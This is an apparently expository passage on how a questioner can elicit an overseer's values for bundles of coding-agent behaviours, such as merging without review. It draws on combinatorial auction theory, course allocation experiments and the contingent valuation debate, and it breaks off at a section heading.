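An overseer asked "All else equal, should the agent merge without review?" will probably answer anyway by imagining a particular situation, saying yes if they picture a careful agent and no if they picture a hasty one. The questioner doesn't know which situation the overseer imagined, and a model that applies the answer to all eight will be wrong in some of them.

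Vendrov and colleagues point out that the strict reading holds if values are additive. The values here aren't, but a partial comparison can still be safe if it mentions every behaviour that interacts with the one in question. Suppose the questioner asks whether an agent that runs the tests and merges should also write a rollback script. The question leaves out upgrades, but the script adds 3 points with or without an upgrade because the two don't interact. The questioner must already know something about the interactions to leave behaviours out safely.

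Vendrov and colleagues tested partial comparisons only by computing how useful the first one would be for simulated users. They did not ask people to answer any, so their results do not show how often people make different assumptions about what a comparison leaves out.

### Demand queries and who does the searching

In a demand query, each behaviour carries a charge, and the overseer says which bundle they would choose given those charges. Making charges meaningful when nobody pays money is a separate problem; here they are in points. Suppose the rollback script has a charge of 2 points and the other behaviours have none. TRM is worth 4 after the charge and TU is still worth 5, so the overseer chooses TU. This answer shows that the overseer ranks TU above all 15 other bundles at those charges, and therefore that TRM is worth at most 2 points more than TU.

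With no charges, the overseer chooses TRM, so TRM is worth at least as much as TU. Together, the two answers show that TRM is worth between 0 and 2 points more than TU, although the overseer hasn't given any numbers.

The query with no charges also finds the best bundle at once, but only because the overseer has searched all 16 bundles, a search the questions were meant to avoid. With 20 behaviours, nobody would go through a million bundles. The overseer would name the best one that came to mind. If the questioner then recorded it as better than all the rest, the record would include comparisons that the overseer never made.

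Blumrosen and Nisan proved that one demand query can replace exponentially many value queries. In their proof, a bidder values every bundle at 2 per item, except for one hidden bundle containing half the items, which is worth 2 more than that. If each item is priced slightly above 2, the hidden bundle is the only one worth buying, so the bidder names it in response to a single demand query. A questioner limited to value queries has to try the half-sized bundles one by one, and with 20 items there are 184,756 of them. The proof counts only the queries and puts no limit on how much the bidder computes. An overseer could answer the demand query easily if they already knew about the hidden bundle, but would otherwise have to search the same 184,756 candidates.

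Blumrosen and Nisan also show that recovering the value of any bundle takes at most m·t demand queries, where m is the number of items and t is the number of binary digits needed to write a value. Four items with values up to 15 would therefore take at most 16 queries. The result assumes free disposal and fails without it. In the example, if charges can't be negative, only six bundles can be the overseer's clear choice: doing nothing, T, R, TM, TU and TRM. TR and TRU can at best tie for first, and the other eight can never come first, even in a tie.

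The questioner therefore cannot learn from any such demand query that MU is worth −11. This is harmless if the agent will carry out exactly the bundle the overseer chose, but it matters a great deal if the agent might misuse its permissions. To learn the value of MU, the questioner could offer rewards (negative charges) for harmful behaviours or simply ask for it.

### A hybrid auction: demand queries first, value queries last

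Since the two kinds of query have different weaknesses, Soumalias and colleagues combined them in the Machine Learning-powered Hybrid Combinatorial Auction (MLHCA), presented at ICML in 2025. In the first rounds, the auctioneer announces prices, asks each bidder which bundle they prefer at those prices, and raises the prices of items that too many bidders want. The auctioneer then trains a neural network on each bidder's answers and uses the networks to choose prices at which demand is likely to match supply. If demand matches supply exactly, the allocation is the best possible and the auction ends. Otherwise, the auctioneer switches to value queries. In each round, the networks predict the best allocation, and each bidder reports the value of their bundle in it, or of another promising bundle if they have already valued that one.

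Earlier auctions of this type often began with value queries, which asked bidders what random bundles were worth to them. Soumalias and colleagues compare this to asking a shopper who wants to bake a birthday cake what 30 frying pans and 500 coconuts are worth. Even a perfect answer would be little use, because most random bundles are ones the bidder doesn't want. Demand queries, which show prices and ask what the bidder would buy, are easier to answer, and the answer points to a bundle the bidder wants. In the simulations, starting with demand queries raised efficiency after the initial queries by up to 20 percentage points. Efficiency here is the total value of the allocation as a share of the highest possible total.

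Soumalias and colleagues also compared how well networks learn from each kind of answer. They simulated the most important bidder in their most realistic market and gave each network 60 answers. The table shows the R² of its predictions, for networks they had tuned to predict random bundles:

| Answers used for training | Random bundles | Bundles the bidder would choose at random prices |
|---|---|---|
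| 60 value | 0.73 | −10.07 |
| 60 demand | 0.24 | −3.07 |
| 40 demand and 20 value | 0.84 | 0.42 |

The network trained only on values did badly on the bundles the bidder would actually choose, because random training bundles rarely resemble them. The network trained only on demand learned the differences between bundles fairly well, but not their overall level. When Soumalias and colleagues allowed for a constant error, its two scores rose to 0.83 and 0.76.

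**Demand queries aren't enough.** Soumalias and colleagues proved that in some auctions no set of demand queries can guarantee much more than 50% efficiency, even if the auctioneer asks infinitely many and the bidders also report the true value of every bundle they choose. Their example has ten identical items and two bidders. The first wants only one item and values it at 100. The second values x items at 9x + x²/25, so each extra item is worth slightly more than the one before.

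The best allocation gives one item to the first bidder and nine to the second, for a total value of 100 + 84.24 = 184.24. But the second bidder never asks for nine. All ten items are worth 94 to the second bidder, or 9.4 each, so this bidder asks for all ten at any price per item below 9.4 and for none at any price above it. The auctioneer allocates only bundles that bidders have asked for, so the best available total is 100, which is 54% of the optimum. Similar examples with more items get arbitrarily close to 50%. A single value query to the second bidder about nine items would let the auction reach the optimum.

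The 50% figure comes from dividing goods between bidders. It doesn't apply to a single overseer, because a demand query with no charges would find that overseer's best bundle. The underlying problem remains, though, since the overseer in the table would never choose some bundles, whatever the charges. If several overseers had to agree on one bundle, the best compromise could be one that none of them would name, whatever the charges.

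**The bridge bid.** Switching from demand queries to value queries can lower efficiency. A demand answer shows only that the chosen bundle is worth at least its price, whereas a value answer gives the full amount, so a good bundle with a low guaranteed value can lose to a worse one whose value is known. MLHCA prevents this with a value query that Soumalias and colleagues call the bridge bid. Just before the switch, the auctioneer asks each bidder for the exact value of the bundle they would currently receive. Soumalias and colleagues proved that efficiency then never falls below the level reached with the demand queries. In the most realistic simulated market, leaving out the bridge bid lowered efficiency by 7.3 percentage points, and recovering the loss took 20 more value queries.

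The same mistake can happen with one overseer. Suppose the charges are 1 point each for T, R and M and 3 for U. The overseer chooses TRM, so TRM is guaranteed to be worth at least 3. The overseer then values TU at 5. Together, the two answers raise TRM's guaranteed value to 4. This is still less than 5, so a questioner who picks the bundle with the highest guaranteed value switches to TU and loses a point. The questioner would have avoided this by asking for the value of TRM before that of any other bundle.

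Soumalias and colleagues tested MLHCA on four standard simulated spectrum markets, with 50 auctions in each. MLHCA used 40 demand and 60 value queries per bidder. They compared it with BOCA, which uses 100 value queries, ML-CCA, which uses 100 demand queries, and the combinatorial clock auction (CCA), which governments use to sell radio licences. The table gives the average percentage of efficiency lost and the number of queries MLHCA needed to significantly exceed the final efficiency of each alternative.

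| Market | MLHCA | BOCA | ML-CCA | CCA | Queries to beat BOCA | Queries to beat ML-CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 0.00 | – | 1.77 | 9.60 | – | 42 |
| LSVM | 0.04 | 0.39 | 8.36 | 17.44 | 58 | 42 |
| SRVM | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 42 | 42 |
| MRVM | 4.81 | 7.77 | 6.94 | 7.53 | 54 | 74 |

MLHCA therefore needed 42% to 58% fewer queries than BOCA, and 26% to 58% fewer than ML-CCA. In LSVM it lost about a tenth as much efficiency as BOCA. The gain in MRVM is small in percentage terms, but that market imitates Canada's 2014 spectrum auction, which raised $5.27 billion, and Soumalias and colleagues estimate that two percentage points of efficiency there are worth over $100 million. Query order also mattered, as a version that asked value queries before demand queries lost up to 5 percentage points of efficiency.

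All these bidders were simulated, and they searched every bundle without effort and answered without mistakes. The results show that mixing the two forms gets more out of a given number of perfect answers. Soumalias and colleagues also argue that MLHCA reduces bidders' mental effort, but they didn't measure effort. They infer the reduction from the lower number of queries and from the view that demand queries are easier.

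### What people get wrong

Evidence on how real people answer comes from students choosing courses. The Wharton business school was considering a new system for allocating course places, in which a computer gives each student a nearly equal budget of artificial money and uses the student's reported preferences to buy the best schedule it can. *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016) tested whether students could report their preferences well enough, in eight laboratory sessions with 132 MBA students in late 2011.

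Each student saw a list of 25 real course sections and filled in a form, where they could give each section a value from 1 to 100 and add a positive or negative "adjustment" for any pair. The form was thus a pairwise model whose terms the students supplied. They had ten minutes and could see at any time which ten schedules ranked highest under their current entries. After trying both the new system and Wharton's existing auction, they answered up to 19 comparison queries about whole schedules and said how strongly they preferred the one they chose.

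The students made little use of the interaction terms. On average, they gave values to about 12 of the 25 sections but entered only 1.08 adjustments for the 300 possible pairs, and the median student entered none. Some may have had no interactions worth reporting, so the low figure alone isn't proof that they made a mistake. But when interactions do exist, leaving them out can lead to bad results, as it did for the overseer who judged the coding agent's four behaviours separately.

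The form correctly predicted 84% of the 1,661 comparisons, and 92% of the 735 in which the student had a strong preference. Even so, three-quarters of the students contradicted their own form at least once. Most contradictions were fairly small. In the median case, the form scored the schedule the student didn't choose 38 points higher, which is about a third of the value of a favourite course. Budish and Kessler found that students had more trouble with cardinal information (how much they liked something) than with ordinal information (which of two things they liked better).

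These errors made the new system look better than it was. According to the forms, 79 students were better off under the new system and 35 under the old one. When Budish and Kessler asked the students directly to compare the two schedules they had received, 56 preferred the one from the new system and 42 the one from the old. The rest had identical schedules or no clear preference. Wharton adopted the new system in 2013, under the name Course Match, so the forms were still accurate enough to be useful.

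Budish and Kessler treat the comparisons as the students' true preferences, which is reasonable but not certain. Nothing was at stake in the laboratory, and a student who made the comparisons carelessly could have contradicted their form even if the form was accurate. The study shows that the two kinds of answer often disagree and supports the view that comparisons are easier, but it does not measure how often the comparisons are wrong.

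A later design, from *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022), uses comparisons to correct what students report on the Course Match form. The system first trains a model of each student's preferences on the form. It then asks the student to compare pairs of schedules, choosing each pair based on the earlier answers, and updates the model. Ten comparisons per student raised average utility by 7–11% and the utility of the worst-off student by 17–29%.

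These gains come from computer experiments built on real data, and nobody has yet shown them with students in a working system. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* reports a gain of 14.2% from 20 comparisons in the same simulator, with unlimited places on every course. The simulated students' mistakes on the form were about as frequent and about as large as those in the Wharton laboratory.

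This design would suit an overseer too. With only the four single values filled in, the form predicts 3 for TR and −3 for TRM. The questioner asks which the overseer prefers, and the overseer picks TRM. This comparison shows that the blank TM and RM terms must add up to more than 6. It doesn't show how that total is split between them, but the questioner now knows to ask about those two terms next.

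The table below compares the forms for n behaviours. It leaves out permission queries, which concern effects rather than bundles, and free-text answers, which someone must first turn into constraints. Budish and Kessler's experiment directly supports only the difficulty with numbers. The other errors are predictions based on how each question works.

| Form | What the answer gives | Work for the overseer | Typical error |
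|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The exact value of one bundle | Putting one bundle on a numerical scale | Wrong or shifting numbers |
| Bound | An upper or lower limit on one bundle | Judging one bundle against a figure | Answer drifts towards the figure named |
| Comparison | One inequality, with no amounts | Judging two whole bundles | Slips when the two are close |
| Best of k | k − 1 inequalities | Reading and judging k bundles | Overlooking a good option; picking the least bad one if "none" is missing |
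| Partial comparison | An inequality for every way of filling in the rest | Thinking about a few behaviours | Imagining one situation and answering for all |
| Demand | 2^n − 1 inequalities, adjusted for charges | Searching all the bundles | Naming the best bundle that comes to mind |

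## Measuring value where there are no market prices

Prices serve three purposes in an auction. They give all bidders a common unit, so the auctioneer can compare one bidder's $5 million with another's $3 million. They make it risky to overstate a value, since the bidder may win a bundle and pay too much for it. They also reflect demand from other bidders, because the price of an item rises when many people want it.

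Market prices give buyers information about rivals, a common unit of value, and a reason not to overstate what something is worth to them. A lone overseer doesn't need information about rivals, but does need substitutes for the other two. Without them, an overseer who scores TRM at 6 points could just as well have said 60, because the points mean nothing outside the questionnaire and the overseer pays nothing for a higher score.

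### A unit for the overseer

A numeraire is the unit in which a person states all their values. Money suits bidders because they always want more of it, and because a dollar is worth about the same to them whichever bundle they win. The second property makes a valuation quasi-linear, which means that an outcome is worth the value of the bundle minus what the bidder pays.

The buyers whom Boutilier and colleagues studied use money to measure things that have no price of their own. A buyer will pay somewhat more, for example, to deal with fewer suppliers. The worth of an outcome x is then:

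u(x) = Σ w(i)·f(i)(x) − c(x)

Here f(i) is the amount of feature i, w(i) is the dollar value of one unit to the buyer, and c is the cost. Suppose one outcome costs $100,000 and involves eight suppliers, while another costs $104,000 and involves five. The buyer can say only that avoiding one supplier is worth between $1,000 and $2,000. The more expensive outcome could then be up to $1,000 worse or up to $2,000 better, so it has the lower maximum regret. If the buyer prefers the more expensive outcome, avoiding a supplier must be worth at least $1,333.

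In Boutilier and colleagues' experience, buyers would give loose bounds like these but resisted exact figures, partly because several people in the company had a say. The finance chief wanted low cost, while the plant managers wanted few suppliers. Buyers often avoided the question by setting a limit, such as five suppliers, and checking how it changed the cost. After a few such trials they picked the outcome they liked best, without knowing whether they had missed a better one. Boutilier and colleagues instead let the buyer tighten the bounds with sliders. In simulated transport auctions with 500 bids, the maximum regret fell quickly over the first few adjustments. The simulated buyer knew the true weights and moved each bound halfway towards them, so the experiment shows that the arithmetic works but does not test whether real buyers would move the sliders in the right direction.

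Minutes of review time are probably the closest thing to money for an overseer, because they are limited and an agent's behaviour uses them up. If the overseer would give up ten minutes to gain one point, then TRM, at 6 points, is worth an hour of their time. "Would you spend an hour to have this done?" is easier to picture than "Is this worth 6 points?"

Minutes vary in value, since the last free half-hour before a deadline is worth more than a half-hour on a quiet afternoon. Merging without review also saves review time, and the overseer has to know whether the value they give M already includes that saving, or they will count it twice. Some harms may not convert into minutes at all. If an overseer refuses to say how many minutes would make up for leaking customer data, that is a valid answer, and the leak should be ruled out separately before anyone compares bundles. The case for minutes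 also rests on the analogy with money, so a questioner should check that answers in minutes and answers in points rank the bundles the same way.

### Budgets of points

Universities don't let students buy course places with real money, so some give them artificial money instead. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* explains that earlier systems based on drafts and bidding rewarded students for misreporting what they wanted. Theorists had also proved that only a dictatorship, in which some students take whatever they like before others get a choice, can both make honesty always the best policy and rule out every swap that would help someone and hurt nobody. In 2011 Eric Budish proposed relaxing both demands a little. Course Match, which Wharton adopted, implements his proposal by looking for prices at which the number of students wanting each course roughly matches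 the number of places.

Artificial money has value when students use it to bid for scarce places that other students also want. If a questioner gives a lone overseer 100 points to spend, there are no competing bids to set prices. The budget still fixes the scale, because the overseer cannot give everything the top score. But if the overseer has to divide the points among single behaviours, the result is an additive model, which cannot fit the example.

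A budget is more useful when it covers many decisions. Suppose the overseer will tolerate only two unreviewed merges a week, and three changes come up. Allowing the merge would raise the value of the best available bundle by 4 points for the first change, 3 for the second and 1 for the third, so the overseer should use the two merges on the first two changes. Any charge between 1 and 3 points per merge would lead to the same decisions. The weekly limit therefore acts like a price, and the charge reflects the fact that merging one change can use up a merge that would have been worth more on another.

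### Artificial charges

The third change in that week could be the one in the running example. With no charges, the overseer picks TRM, which is worth 6. Now the questioner puts a charge of 2 points on M:

| Bundle | Value | After the charge |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | 6 | 4 |
| TU | 5 | 5 |
| TRU | 5 | 5 |
| TRMU | 5 | 3 |
| TM | 3 | 1 |

The overseer now picks TU or TRU. As with the earlier charge on the rollback script, the two choices show, without a value query, that TRM is worth between 0 and 2 points more than TU (the true gap is 1). Further charges can narrow the range. At a charge of 0.5 points the overseer would go back to TRM, and at 1.5 they would again drop the merge, so the gap lies between 0.5 and 1.5 points.

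The charge at which the overseer switches is the difference in value between the best bundle with M and the best bundle without it, which is what M adds when the overseer can rearrange everything else. This is 1 point, although M is worth −6 alone and adds 4 to TR. The switching charge is 1 point for R and 5 points for T. The overseer would take up U only for a reward of at least 1 point. These figures can't serve as weights in an additive model, because those for T, R and M add up to 7, while the three together are worth 6.

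All of this depends on the overseer treating the charge as real. An overseer who has decided that TRM is right may pick it whatever the charge, because nobody will collect it. Economists have dealt with the same problem for decades.

### Asking the public what a lake is worth

Contingent valuation is a survey method for valuing things that nobody buys or sells. It asks respondents whether they would pay a hypothetical price for something, such as a cleaner lake. Its most disputed use is measuring what Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, describes as passive use value. For example, people may be willing to pay to protect a wilderness they will never visit, and none of their purchases would reveal this.

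Large sums have depended on the answers. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, recounts how Alaska hired economists to estimate the damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill and Exxon hired others to refute them. The dispute resumed after the 2010 BP spill, when BP paid for research critical of the method. Whitehead defends the method and worked for the State of Florida on the BP spill, so researchers on both sides have worked for paying clients.

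In the usual design, each household sees one randomly chosen cost and answers yes or no, which is in effect a demand query about a single good. The share of yes answers should fall as the cost rises. Suppose 60% say yes at $50 and 20% say yes at $100. Then 60% of people would pay at least $50, and 20% would pay at least another $50, so the average willingness to pay is at least 0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 = $40. Economists call this lower bound the Turnbull estimate.

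Survey respondents often take little notice of the price. In *Reply to Whitehead*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2020) examined 15 datasets from Whitehead's earlier papers. In 12 of them, the share of respondents saying yes rose at least once when the cost increased. At the highest cost in each survey, between 14% and 53% still said yes. The results from their own data were similar, at 15% to 45%. Whitehead points out that small samples can produce an occasional rise by chance, but chance doesn't explain why so many respondents accept the highest price.

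A questioner can test an overseer for the same fault by raising the charge well past any plausible switching point. In the example, any charge on M above 1 point should change the answer. If the overseer keeps the merge at charges of both 2 and 20 points, either M is far more valuable than the earlier answers implied or the overseer is ignoring the charge. Asking for the values of TRM and TU would show which explanation is right.

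### Paying the same for more

People in these surveys sometimes offer barely more for a much larger good, a failing known as insensitivity to scope. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) recall in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that in 1993 a panel appointed by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) listed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope" of the damage among the faults that would make a survey unreliable. In 2012 Desvousges, Mathews and Train reviewed the studies that had tested for scope and found that only a little more than a third passed.

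Whitehead objects to how the critics counted studies. A study passed if its scope effect was statistically significant, failed if it was not, and was mixed if it reported both results. One of his own papers counted as mixed because it reported how the result changed under different assumptions. Another passed, but only after a referee called the same kind of checking "nonsense" and the editor made him remove it. The count therefore partly measures how much each paper disclosed. Significance is also a weak test, because an effect can be statistically significant and still far too small. The critics made this complaint about an Oklahoma study by Chapman and others, who replied that the critics had misread it.

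Embedding is a related problem in which people value a part as much as the whole. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch described two forms. In perfect embedding, people offer the same for a small good as for a larger one that contains it. In regular embedding, people offer much less for the small good if the interviewer has just asked about the larger one, so the value they give it depends on the order of the questions.

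The example overseer's answers look exactly like perfect embedding. T is worth 2 points, and so is TR, which adds a rollback script. The equal values are reasonable here because T and the script guard against the same bad change. But from these two values alone, a questioner cannot tell whether the overseer sees that overlap or just hears "safety measures" both times and gives the same score. Bundles that include merging show the difference, because adding the script to TM raises its value from 3 points to 6, while an overseer who ignored the script would have given TM and TRM the same value.

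Defenders of contingent valuation point out that embedding is not peculiar to their surveys. Bishop (2018) reports that it also occurs with private goods and in experiments with real transactions. This weakens the popular explanation that respondents are buying the good feeling of supporting a worthy cause, since few people get that feeling from ordinary shopping. If embedding persists even when people really pay, making the charges real won't be enough to remove it from an overseer's answers.

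### Do the parts add up?

The most direct test for bundles is to have some people value a whole package and others value its parts, then compare the totals. The critics Desvousges, Mathews and Train published such a test in 2015, based on the Oklahoma survey. Poultry litter had polluted a river and a lake, and the state could speed up their recovery with alum, a chemical treatment. In the whole package, the river would recover in about 10 years instead of 50 and the lake in about 20 instead of 60. The researchers divided this gain into four steps and gave each step to a separate group. One group, for example, was told that the river would recover in 10 years anyway and was asked whether to pay for the lake to recover in 50 years instead of 60. The values of the four steps added up to about three times the value of the whole.

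Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality"*, argues that the adding-up test was not a proper one. The second part of a package should be valued by people who already have the first part and have paid for it, because having the first part can make the second less useful and paying for it leaves them less money. In the survey, the earlier parts were provided at no cost to the respondents. If respondents valued each part as though they had bought nothing else, the values of the parts should add up to more than the value of the whole, and the result would support the method.

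Desvousges and colleagues answer that respondents knew which improvements were already coming, so their answers reflected any loss of usefulness. They also estimated the effect of having less money and found it too small to matter. Whitehead replies that people may keep a small mental budget for the environment. If someone earns $50,000 but sets aside only $200 for good causes, a $100 payment is a trivial share of their income but half of that budget. The critics say this doesn't help the method, because people who keep separate budgets aren't maximising utility, so their willingness to pay no longer measures welfare.

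They also disagree about the statistics. In one of Whitehead's comparisons, the parts came to $1,079 and the whole to $445. He had concluded that these were compatible because their margins of error overlapped. Desvousges and colleagues showed that the difference was significant, with a t-statistic of 2.44 (anything above about 1.96 is significant at the usual level). Whitehead concedes the mistake, but says he had also used the wrong kind of interval. On his new calculation, the whole is worth between $234 and $2,062, a range that includes his $1,114 figure for the sum of the parts. This is weak support for the method, because with an interval that wide the whole could be worth a fifth of the parts or nearly twice as much.

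Part of the dispute concerns free disposal. Some of Whitehead's models let people place a negative value on a clean-up, and the value of the second step was negative in 77% of his simulated estimates. Desvousges and colleagues call negative values implausible for an environmental programme. Whitehead answers that citizens can't throw away a government policy they dislike. Whoever is right about Oklahoma, an overseer's negative value for M is real, and a survey that allowed only positive answers would miss it.

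Bishop and Boyle (2021), in *On Adding-Up as a Validity Criterion for Stated-Preference Studies*, accept that the test follows from standard theory but say it raises practical problems. The test is easier to run with an overseer. The values are in points, which nobody spends, so the argument about money already paid does not apply (unless the charges are in minutes and the overseer has only an hour). The steps are also simple to describe. Starting with the rollback script, the overseer should say that R adds 1 point, that merging then subtracts 3, and that running the tests then adds 8, for a total of 6. Starting with the tests should give different steps but the same total, and a direct question about TRM should give that total too. An overseer who behaved like the Oklahoma respondents would give steps adding up to 18.

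One person can't replace separate groups, because an overseer who remembers answering "1, then −3, then 8" can add the numbers and answer 6 without thinking about the bundle. The questioner should leave some days between asking about the individual changes and asking about the bundle, or mix these questions with others about different changes.

### Preferences that form during the questioning

A failed test may mean that respondents have definite values but report them badly. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, draws the harsher conclusion that many of them have no stable preferences and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". He had once been dubious but fairly hopeful about the method, and called it hopeless after two more decades of research.

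Some psychological studies fit his view. In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) showed people one-line descriptions of public problems, each with a one-line remedy. Some people said how much they would contribute, while others rated the remedy or how satisfying it would be to contribute. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* reports that, across 16 such issues, the average sum people offered closely tracked simple ratings of how important the threat was. The dollar amounts may have expressed little more than how strongly people felt. They also depended on the form of payment. According to *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, a psychological model of altruism could explain what people said they would pay except when the question called the payment a tax.

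In *From Hopeless to Curious?*, Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) dispute Hausman's verdict. They say that he reviewed the evidence selectively, though they claim only to show that the question is still open. According to Whitehead, many researchers had moved on to choice experiments in the 1990s. In these, people choose between a few options that differ in several features, including price, and researchers infer the trade-offs from their choices. This avoids asking for an amount but doesn't settle whether the preferences existed beforehand. A 2017 book, with BP funding for all but one chapter, criticises contingent valuation and extends the criticism to choice experiments.

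If an overseer's preferences form during the questioning, the valuation v depends partly on the questions. Maximum regret is still well defined, since it depends only on the answers given, but a regret of zero would mean only that the questioner has found the best bundle for that series of questions. A different series might have led to a different bundle. The simplest check is to ask the same overseer the questions in a different order a few weeks later and see whether TRM still wins. If the order of TRM and TU reverses, the overseer has no firm preference between them, and the questioner should report that and stop looking for the exact gap.

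The surveys asked members of the public about rivers, lakes and health risks, so they don't show how large any of these effects would be among people who supervise software agents. Insensitivity to scope seems likely to carry over, so an overseer may give much the same score to five automatic upgrades a day as to fifty. Order effects are likely too, because any series of queries has an order. The way a query describes what the overseer gives up probably matters as well, since "risk points" and "minutes of your time" invite different attitudes, much as taxes and donations do. Other problems should be milder, because an overseer who has merged hundreds of changes has seen the results of a bad one, whereas few Oklahomans had ever paid to make a lake cleaner. This advantage shrinks when the agent does something new, or when the harm falls on people the overseer never meets.

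### Several overseers with no common unit

Adding values across people requires a unit that means the same to all of them. Suppose a second overseer, responsible for security, gives 3 points to TR, 1 to TU and −3 to TRM. The table shows the two overseers' combined values with these numbers, with the second overseer's numbers doubled, and with the second overseer's numbers divided by ten.

| Bundle | First overseer | Second overseer | Sum | Second doubled | Second divided by ten |
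|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR | 2 | 3 | 5 | **8** | 2.3 |
| TU | 5 | 1 | **6** | 7 | 5.1 |
| TRM | 6 | −3 | 3 | 0 | **5.7** |

Each version has a different winner, even though the preferences are the same in all three for the second overseer, who ranks the bundles in the same order and would make the same choices between lotteries. The sum depends on a scale that each person picked arbitrarily. Bidders avoid this problem by using money, but this gives the rich more say. Equal budgets of points would set a common scale, but only by assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake. Course allocation doesn't require adding up values, because each student gets a different schedule, but overseers who share one agent all get the same bundle.

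If all the overseers accept a common unit, they don't have to agree on exact values. Boutilier and colleagues note that people inside a buying company can stop negotiating over the weights once the maximum regret is small, because they could then gain little by continuing.

Without a common unit, the questioner can still ask each person whether a proposal is acceptable. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies AI deployments that need every stakeholder's approval. Each stakeholder has a private value for every option and a private minimum standard, perhaps set by the system already in use. A proposal can be a lottery over options, such as sending 90% of requests to a capable model and 10% to a safer one. Stakeholders accept a proposal if its average value to them reaches their minimum.

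Two overseers can both accept a lottery over options even when there is no single option they both accept. Suppose the first overseer needs an average of at least 3 points and the second at least 1.5. The first rejects TR, and the second rejects TU and TRM. But if the agent does TR on half of the changes and TU on the other half, the first overseer averages 3.5 and the second 2, so both accept. They would also accept any other share of TU from a third to three-quarters, with TR on the remaining changes. If the second overseer doubles every number, the minimum doubles too and the same lotteries remain acceptable, so there is no need to compare one overseer's points with the other's.

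Choo and colleagues give an example with three stakeholders and three options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Average under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Stakeholder 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option is acceptable to all three people, but all three accept a lottery that picks option 1 with probability 25%, option 2 with 60% and option 3 with 15%.

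The questioner sees only yes-or-no answers, not these numbers. In the basic procedure, the questioner proposes a lottery over the bundles and asks each overseer in turn whether they accept it. When an overseer rejects it, the questioner finds out exactly which lotteries that overseer would accept. The questioner first asks about each bundle alone, then mixes an acceptable bundle with an unacceptable one and repeatedly halves the range of possible shares to find where the answer changes. The second overseer, for example, accepts TR alone and tolerates up to 75% TU or up to 25% TRM mixed into it. These two limits are enough to determine every lottery over the three bundles that this overseer would accept. The questioner then proposes a new lottery that respects all the limits found so far, and repeats the process until everyone accepts or the limits contradict each other.

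Choo and colleagues prove that the procedure always finds an acceptable lottery if one exists and otherwise shows that there is none. If there is none, the overseers know to stop searching for a compromise among the existing options and add a new one, such as merging after a brief review. The number of questions has to grow at least in proportion to the number of people and, even for one person, in proportion to the number of options. Sixteen bundles are manageable, but twenty behaviours produce about a million, so somebody would have to draw up a shortlist first.

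Using accept-or-reject answers, a questioner can find a lottery that everyone accepts, but it may be far from the one with the highest total value. If no lottery satisfies everyone, finding the one that satisfies the most people is computationally hard (NP-hard), even for a questioner who knows everyone's values and the minimum each person will accept.

The model can represent a veto. An overseer who will not tolerate any chance of an unreviewed merge can give every bundle without M the full value of 1, give the others 0, and set the minimum at 1. But the proofs of these results assume that people never make mistakes, and Choo and colleagues leave noisy answers to later work. They also set aside strategic answers, although a single overseer can end the search at once by rejecting every option.

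## How many questions a bundle valuation takes

The number of questions needed depends mainly on what the questioner can safely assume beforehand. With the right assumptions, a few dozen answers can be enough even for twenty behaviours.

### With no assumptions

Suppose the questioner knows only that the empty bundle is worth zero and can ask only value queries. Any bundle the overseer hasn't valued could still be the best, so the questioner has to ask about all 2^n − 1 non-empty bundles to be certain of finding the best one. That is 15 queries for the coding agent and 1,048,575 for twenty behaviours. Even if the questioner knew that exactly one bundle was valuable, finding it would take about 524,000 queries on average for twenty behaviours.

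Finding the best bundle by pairwise comparison still takes at least 2^n − 1 questions for n behaviours. There are 2^n bundles, counting the empty one, and any bundle that has never lost could still be the best, so the questioner must continue until all but one have lost. Each comparison has only one loser. That many questions is also enough, because the questioner can compare the winner of each comparison with the next bundle. Asking for the best of five eliminates four bundles at a time, which reduces the count for twenty behaviours to 262,144 questions, but the overseer still has to look at every bundle.

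### Dividing items between bidders

The number 2^n − 1 also appears in a well-known result about auctions, but the claim is different. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that any procedure that always finds the best division of n items between two or more bidders must sometimes convey at least 2^n − 1 numbers, as many as in a complete list of one bidder's values. The bound covers every kind of message, including answers to demand queries, and holds even if the bidders are honest and have free disposal.

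Their argument gives each bidder a mirror-image rival. If the first bidder's valuation is v, the rival values a bundle at what the first bidder would lose by giving it up:

ṽ(S) = v(all items) − v(all items except S)

Every division between a bidder with some valuation and a bidder with its mirror image is worth the same total. Suppose that two different valuations, v and u, led to the same exchange of messages and the same division when each was paired with its own mirror image. Each bidder reacts only to the messages and their own values, so the same exchange would also occur between v and the mirror image of u, and between u and the mirror image of v. But the same division can be best for both of these pairs only if v and u are identical. Each valuation therefore needs its own exchange of messages, and the messages must carry enough information to tell all the valuations apart.

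Accepting a worse division doesn't reduce the communication needed by much. With two bidders, selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder always achieves at least half of the maximum total value. Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing more than half takes at least 184,756 bits for 20 items.

None of this applies to a single overseer. An overseer who knows which of a million bundles is best can identify it with 20 yes-or-no answers, one for each behaviour. The million value queries are needed because each query asks about only one bundle and the overseer has to work out how good each bundle is, not because the overseer has that much to communicate.

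The communication problem returns when two overseers share an agent and want the bundle with the highest total value. If their preferences can take any form, they may have to convey a whole table of values before anyone can be sure which bundle that is. Suppose the second overseer's value for each bundle is the negative of the first's. Every bundle then has a total value of zero, and the earlier mirror-image argument applies.

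### What structure saves

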